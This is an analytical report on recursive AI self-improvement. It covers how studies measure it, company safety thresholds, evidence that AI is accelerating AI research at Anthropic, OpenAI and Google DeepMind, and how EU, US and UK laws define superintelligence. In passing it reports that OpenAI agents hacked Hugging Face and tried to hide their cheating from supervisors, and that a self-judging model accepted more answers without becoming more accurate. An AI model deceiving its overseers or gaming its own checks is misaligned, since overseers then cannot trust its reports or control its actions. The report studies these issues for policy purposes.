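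Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to choose the changes. Only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop, so many of the other results could come from one lucky run. Of the 26 studies that claimed to produce a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

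These figures may be too high. In a random sample that a person coded independently, 45% of the recursive self-improvement studies used properly separate tasks and 14% evaluated reruns. The gap between the two kinds of evidence was about the same, which is the more important result. The audit doesn't show that the untested claims are false. It also covers only published research, so it can't establish what AI companies have achieved internally.

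A common substitute for the swap test compares a run in which the improver can change with a run in which it can't. This shows whether letting it change helps overall. But the two runs soon contain different agents, so it is hard to tell whether the improver got better or the system became easier to improve. A fair test also has to rule out extra search as the cause of the improvement. If a loop makes 1,000 attempts, the original system should get a similar number, because it might have found an equally good result with more attempts.

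Chen and colleagues also describe loops that did well on their own tests but not on the actual task. In one study, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for.

### The thresholds in company safety rules

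AI companies need a working definition of self-improvement for their own safety rules, because they have promised precautions once AI reaches a certain point. The Rundown AI described three of these thresholds in September 2026:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "Critical" level at fully automated AI research and development. One sign of this would be sustained improvement across generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024.
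- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version effective from 8 July 2026, sets its threshold at AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a sharp acceleration of development through automated research.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its threshold at AI that could fully automate a Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

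OpenAI's threshold is reached when an advance that took a year in 2024 would take about ten weeks. The company's policy is to halt further development at that point until it has defined suitable safeguards. This wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way.

The companies define self-improvement by how much human work AI replaces, what it costs and how fast progress becomes. These measures suit their purpose, since they worry that new abilities will arrive faster than people can check them, but they give very different results from the academic scales. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent that improves it, which puts it close to the top of the five levels, yet it couldn't replace a research team and is far below all three thresholds. A company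 could cross the staffing thresholds by automating all its research, even if each new model were no better at research than the last.

Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold has been hard to apply. This is probably partly because AI takes over parts of many jobs before it can do the whole of any one, so there may be no clear day when it becomes able to replace the workforce. OpenAI's measure of speed avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which advances count as equivalent to those of 2024. Speed also doesn't show whether people or AI are directing the work, because a large staff with excellent tools might achieve the same acceleration.

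### Four questions for any claim

A reader can compare claims about self-improvement, whatever definition the claimant uses, by asking four questions:

1. **Who chooses the goal?** "Build a better model" leaves far more to the AI than "make this function faster", even though a person gives both instructions.
2. **Who proposes the changes?** An AI that picks from a list of options that engineers wrote has much less freedom than one that can rewrite any part of its code.
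3. **Who judges the changes?** If people wrote the test, they are still judging, even when it runs automatically. It matters whether the AI can alter the test, and whether anyone checks the result by other means.
4. **Did the improver itself get better?** A higher score for the final system doesn't answer this, but a swap test can.

The first three questions measure self-direction, and the fourth measures whether the improvement is recursive. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a stricter version of the fourth, which requires that the improved improver can produce an even better one. An AI that makes one useful change to its own method and then gets stuck would pass the swap test but fail the stricter version.

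*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) answers the questions separately for one robot agent in simulation. The AI proposes changes to the robot's harness, and the system keeps a change only after trying it in a physics simulator. The AI follows a written method for proposing changes, and the system can rewrite that method too. Five separate improvement runs produced harnesses that succeeded in 18 to 42 more of 99 unseen trials than the original. The system also adopted one change to the method, but the results across runs didn't establish that the new version was better.

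## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The published systems that rewrite their own harnesses are small compared with the research that AI companies do in private. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released some figures on that research, and an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

When reading these figures, it helps to separate three claims: AI does more of the work, progress has become faster, and AI is the reason progress has become faster. A company can hand more research to AI without progressing faster if the extra work isn't worth much. Its progress can also speed up simply because it bought more computers.

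### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. AI may also write longer code for the same function, and people use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Nobody would have taken that on, so the company gained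 the fixes but didn't save four years of labour.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median estimate was that their overall output with Claude Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and such estimates can be very wrong. In a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The trial shows that the staff's impressions are poor evidence, though they may still be gaining from AI, since Mythos Preview is much stronger than the AI tested. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the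 level of risk.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that, by this measure, Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

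At the second-highest grade, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

This measure covers far more of the research process than a count of lines of code, though it relies on Claude to grade Claude's work. It also doesn't show whether the 26% includes the most important decisions, such as which model the company trains next.

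Google DeepMind measures human involvement by code change, a different unit from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. The two companies' figures can't show which has automated more, because people also had some part in all the work that Anthropic measured.

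In October 2025 Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Interns usually work on problems that someone else has chosen, so even a very good automated intern would leave people in charge of the direction of the research.

### What Claude can do on a set problem

Anthropic has also tested Claude directly on research tasks. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

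The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. The test is better evidence of how quickly Claude has improved at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

In a second experiment, which left more to the AI, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, when the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100%, when it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers got 80%, a score of 97% would mean that the strong model got about 79% right under weak supervision.

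Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, but they had around ten times as many working hours as the two people. The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which are difficult parts of research. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

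Choosing what to do next is closer to what Anthropic calls research taste. The company found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. For each one, it showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

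Anthropic picked these moments because the person's choice had room for improvement, which gave Claude an advantage. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% win rates both apply to Mythos Preview, moments with room for improvement would have to make up more than two-thirds of all decisions before it beat researchers overall. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests improvement, but with so few cases, chance could account for several points of it.

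In its outside tests, METR also found that models had weak judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether progress has become faster

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and most of the tasks are in software. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

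One estimate is that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend Anthropic gives. Over a year, the old trend multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 and the new one multiplies it by 10. This is strong evidence of faster progress on tasks that a program can mark, but much weaker evidence about research that takes judgement.

METR also did the most detailed study of a single company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025,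 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR considers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The estimate also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in pace before or after. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document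 gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

The most dramatic change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in November, using some of OpenAI's own code as the unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that tracking this number is key to understanding progress in AI.

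Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from the results for 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that its models typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown, since each further increase in computing power normally reduces loss by less.

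The ratio is so large partly because loss had hardly changed before, and it does not show that OpenAI's progress as a whole is seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The models improved greatly over that time, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149.

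Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained when he published the company's loss curve in December that loss misses this later stage entirely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still regards loss as an excellent research tool. OpenAI's figures have other weaknesses. The set of unseen text is small, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

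General capability scores haven't shown the same break. In a December note, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the discrepancy, OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but little evidence of how fast AI is progressing overall.

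### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. In October, it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

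Both statements can be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the loose definition, in which AI helps build its successors, whereas the October report was about whether progress had sped up. If improvements get harder to find every year, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its pace. AI would then be a major factor in every gain without speeding up progress.

The dates could explain part of the difference, because the October figures describe work from before the interview. But a few weeks is a short time for AI's effect to go from undetectable to major. The October report is also stronger evidence about speed, because it uses a measured index, while the interview gives an executive's opinion.

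### Whether AI is the cause

METR's staff guess that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but they say this estimate is substantially uncertain. They are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but they think other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. They also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

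Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% and have to take it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's judgement is still more credible than an outsider's guess, because METR took no payment and had unusually good access.

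Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up software improvement to double the overall rate of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI capability depends on both training compute and software. If each has contributed half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast.

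Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, because testing ideas also takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times the labour (the square of three). Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for all this, Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

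Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the result of her calculation. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, since such self-reports are unreliable. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024. Capability scores for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for the faster progress, because they weren't good enough then. The rate of improvement for Anthropic's models doubled similarly, but only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement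 learning later.

Some of Epoch AI's results fit this explanation. Several measures of capability accelerated around the time of the first reasoning models, but an index based on WeirdML V2 didn't. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If AI assistance had made every part of research faster, progress on WeirdML V2 should probably have sped up too.

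A one-off gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's progress at a steady, faster pace, as it did OpenAI's after 2024. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, at least while the returns to research stay high. One year of data since October 2025 is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

OpenAI's recent fall in loss also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the fall comes at about the same time as Spud, a model from around March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. By this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied all the improvements its staff had saved up, and used computing power it couldn't use before. This is a guess, but it accounts for both the flat period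 and the sudden drop, whereas AI assistance alone explains only the drop.

The evidence that AI does more of the work of AI development is very strong. Progress has probably sped up at Anthropic, and time horizons suggest that the best public models are also improving faster on checkable tasks, but Google DeepMind's steady index shows that progress hasn't sped up everywhere. AI is plausibly a large part of the reason for the speedup at Anthropic, but the public evidence for this is thin because most of it is METR's judgement about data it can't publish.

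Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that applies when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it.

### What would settle it

Researchers could first remove the effect of larger training runs by comparing training methods at the same computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on every combination of old and new, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company could repeat this comparison every few months with its private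 methods to see whether efficiency was rising faster.

Such a test would have two limits. Improvements that help small models may not help large ones. Patel and Han warn of this for data quality in particular. And a company that spends more on experiments will find better methods sooner, with or without AI, so it would also have to publish how much computing power its researchers used.

To measure how much AI contributes, a company would have to withhold it from some of the work. METR's 2025 trial did this for individual programming tasks, and a company could do the same for research projects that last weeks. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, and one Anthropic employee had not written any code in about five months. A more practical version would give some teams the newest model and others the model from a year earlier. If the teams with the newest model didn't make faster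 progress, it would be hard to argue that better AI was driving the acceleration. The trial could still miss some benefits, because all the teams would share tools and infrastructure that AI had improved.

The last missing figure is AI's share of the decisions about research direction. When a company finishes a model, it could list the changes that improved it most and record whether a person or an AI first proposed each one, decided to test it, and decided to keep it. Counting only the important changes would avoid the main weakness in Anthropic's 26%, because many routine tasks couldn't outweigh one important idea. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI used the same method, outsiders could compare the companies.

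## Whether the law needs to define AGI or superintelligence

Regulators could act on figures like these only if a law made a company's duties depend on them. The EU's AI Act doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its nearest category is the general-purpose AI model, which covers any model that can do many kinds of work. Several bills in the United States and Britain define superintelligence, mostly to ban it.

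### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Every provider of such a model has a few basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that if a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025.

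Under the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if its reach gives it a significant effect on the EU market. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). According to the Act's *Recital 111*, this figure should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and regulators should also use benchmarks.

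The Act comes closest to addressing self-improvement in *Recital 110*, where its list of possible systemic risks includes models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models". The EU's code of practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, makes loss of control one of four risks that companies following the code must always assess. The possible sources of that risk include AI that improves itself or creates other AI autonomously.

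A provider therefore has to consider self-improvement when it assesses a model's risks. But self-improvement doesn't determine whether the provider has these duties. It would have the same duties for a model that could never train another, if training that model took enough computing power.

### How the category differs from AGI

Doing many tasks competently is a much lower standard than matching people at all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 27% of the score an AGI would need, yet it could already write, translate and program well enough to be a general-purpose model. That category covers today's chatbots as well as any AGI or superintelligence companies might sell, so they can't escape their duties by arguing that a model falls short of AGI.

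The Act also compares models with other models, whereas definitions of AGI compare them with people. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, high-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a company releases a better model, unlike Genewein and colleagues' fixed bar for superintelligence. In principle, a model could match people at everything and still fall below the EU's standard because other models were more capable, though its training would probably have taken more than 10²⁵ operations anyway.

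Computing power has an advantage over ability as a threshold because companies can estimate it when they reserve machines for a training run, whereas nobody can test a model's ability until the model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out that providers should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so regulators can hear about a model before its training begins.

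The disadvantage of a compute threshold is that the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would need a tenth as many in a little over two years. With Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take 15 months. If AI speeds up research, the threshold will go out of date even faster, at the time when regulators would need it most.

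The Act also regulates the company that provides a model, not the process that produced it. Suppose one company employs a thousand engineers to design a model, and another has an AI design an equally capable one without human engineers. If both models took the same computing power to train, both companies would have the same duties.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that does define superintelligence. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses the term for AI that has all of the following traits, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

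- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The bill's definition of superintelligence therefore requires self-modification. An AI that couldn't change itself would not qualify even if it outperformed ten thousand experts. One that could would only need to match people in most domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

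The phrase "its own functions" is also a rather poor description of most of the self-improvement that researchers discuss. A model that designs and trains a separate successor has not modified itself. Recital 110 covers this case better because it refers to training other models.

The bill's definition of AI still refers to "human-defined objectives", a phrase that the OECD and the EU have dropped. On a strict reading, the definition might not cover a superintelligence that has only its own goals.

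These flaws would do little harm because almost nothing in the bill depends on the definition. Its duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model on request. They couldn't release a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only what the programme studies. Officials would estimate whether AI systems could become superintelligent and propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation. They would also report on how well the tested systems can automate AI development.

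MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for creating an institution that could keep the government informed about a fast-changing field. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, and in June 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

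### Proposals for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published in October 2025. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Signatories want a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand. A court would have to decide where superintelligence begins in order to enforce such a ban, even though people can sign the statement without agreeing on that point.

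On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording would have banned AGI too, and perhaps systems short of AGI, since a broad range of tasks can be much less than nearly all tasks.

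The text they introduced three weeks later sets a higher threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, to qualify, a system now has to either beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or be capable of devising and executing a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

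Press accounts differ on how the bill treats self-modification. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Neither account includes self-modification in the definition of superintelligence.

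The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some current employees of AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, using text from the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes its target as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This test doesn't require human-level performance or self-improvement, although Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence could improve itself. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more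 than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government opposes it. Bills that don't come from the government very rarely become law.

### Whether lawmakers should wait

In 2022 Mahler advised regulating existing narrow AI first, because AGI was uncertain. Many governments still prefer to rely on the rules they have. In September 2026 all 20 members of the G20 endorsed principles that recommend applying each sector's existing rules rather than creating new regulators for AI, according to the news site Forkast.

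Sector rules work well when AI does a job that someone already regulates. A medical regulator can test software that diagnoses cancer, and a financial regulator can examine software that approves loans. But no existing regulator is responsible for an AI that a company uses to design its next AI, so sector rules don't cover the activity that matters most for self-improvement.

Lawmakers who wait also assume that they will have time to respond later. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. Chan and colleagues estimate a tenfold speed-up within about 17 months of full automation. That estimate may well be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, a legislature that started only at full automation would be much too slow.

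This is a good argument for giving regulators powers in advance, but a weaker argument for defining AGI. The AI Act could already require the developer of an AGI to assess its risks, without anyone deciding whether the model was an AGI.

### Defining superintelligence by its outcome

The British bill and the second half of the Sanders–Casar definition depend on what an AI could do to people. This approach avoids the long dispute about which tasks count and which humans to compare AI with. It also covers a system that is superhuman only at hacking and persuasion, which might be very dangerous without being general.

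A legal definition would be hard to enforce. Suppose prosecutors say that a company's new model could disable the government's emergency communications and keep itself running, and the company denies it. Nobody can safely settle this by letting the model try. A court would have to rely on smaller tests, such as whether the model can break into a copy of one network or avoid a monitoring program, and experts would disagree about what those results imply. If the court waited for conclusive evidence, the authorities might no longer be able to enforce its judgment.

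Supporters can answer that both bills refer to what a system can do, so regulators wouldn't have to wait for an attack. Governments already close factories before anyone gets hurt if inspectors judge them dangerous. But those inspectors usually have detailed standards for things like pressure valves or fire exits, which engineers can read before they build anything. There are no comparable standards for the ability to disempower humanity, and an engineer who could face 20 years in prison needs to know in advance what is illegal.

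An outcome is therefore more useful as a statement of what a regulator should prevent than as the definition of a crime. The regulator could then turn that outcome into specific tests and update them as AI changes.

### Defining it by precursors

The alternative is to regulate what developers need to build superintelligence. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, which include the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing it. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence outright but is more cautious about restricting precursors, because many also have ordinary uses. For example, the chips used to train a dangerous model could also train one that helps doctors.

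Physical precursors are the easiest to define. The draft bill from Sanders's office would halt the construction of new AI data centres, and inspectors can see whether someone is building one. ControlAI considers this too blunt and says it would leave other countries free to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to solve that problem, which would limit the size of training runs and restrict some AI research in every participating country. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, but officials would mostly check computing power and would never have to measure whether a system was superintelligent.

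An AI's abilities can also be precursors, but they are harder to define. For example, a literal ban on AI that modifies its own functions would have covered the Darwin Gödel Machine, a modest research project, but it could miss a far more capable model that trained a successor without modifying itself.

Deception raises a similar problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, even by its sponsors' account. One supporting example is the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which Sanders's announcement mentioned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that those agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. If the bill bans every AI that can deceive people, as Roll Call's account suggests, it could apply to models that companies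 already have.

The ability to automate AI research is a better precursor, because it would let a self-improvement loop run without people. It also applies whether a model changes itself or builds another model. But it is hard to decide how much automation is enough. AI companies already use this ability as a threshold in their own safety rules, and Anthropic has found its version hard to apply.

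### A term that companies can dispute

Any legal definition would also change what companies say about their models. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, OpenAI's president suggested that the AGI era had begun. The claim was good publicity, but if the ban had been law, it could have been evidence of a crime under the definition in the summary Sanders and Casar published that day. Such a law would give companies a strong reason to emphasise whatever their models still did badly, and they would always find something among the thousands of possible tasks.

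OpenAI and Microsoft struggled to make their AGI clause workable and eventually dropped it, although they had negotiated it themselves and could rewrite it whenever they agreed. A government can't amend a law as easily during a dispute, and a company threatened with closure would have far more reason to fight over the wording.

Politicians don't use the words consistently either. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A law can give a word its own meaning, as the AI Act does with "general-purpose AI model", but people have defined "superintelligence" in conflicting ways for decades.

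This is a good reason to avoid the terms where a threshold in operations or a specific test would do. It is a weaker objection to an outright ban, because a ban on "models that pass the following tests" would lead to much the same disputes with companies, though judges would at least have test results to look at.

### One model that trains the next

Suppose a company produces three models in a row and keeps the first two in its laboratory:

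- Model A took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It does AI research as well as the company's own researchers but is worse than most adults at many other tasks.
- Model B is A's design. Its training run takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and A uses another 4 × 10²⁴ to produce the training data. B is better than A at everything but still below the human level at many tasks.
- Model C is B's design and takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total. It outperforms people in most domains, and the company plans to sell it.

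| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: systemic risk, by computing power | No | Over the figure, but may be exempt as research | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal: duty to take part in testing | No | No | No |
| Sanders–Casar: pause | No | Depends on whether A's data count | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar: ban, by human performance | No | No | Yes |
| British bill: ability to defeat human authorities | Probably not | Probably not | Only if it has that ability |
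| Ability to automate AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model B exceeds the AI Act's threshold, though its training run alone would not, because Recital 111 also counts the computing power used to produce synthetic data. This brings B's total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But the company uses B only for research and never sells it, so it could argue that B isn't a general-purpose model under the Act. In that case, the Commission might first hear about this line of models when the company planned C, after one AI had already designed another.

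The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover any of the three models because none takes 10²⁶ operations. C might meet the bill's definition of superintelligence if it could also modify itself in ways that escaped control, but the company would still have no duty to let anyone test it.

The Sanders–Casar pause would stop C before its training started, whereas the ban based on human performance would apply only once C existed and someone had tested it. Prosecutors might try to apply the ban to B earlier, because the September summary includes AI that someone could easily modify to reach the banned level. But B produced C as a new model, which would be hard to call a modification of B.

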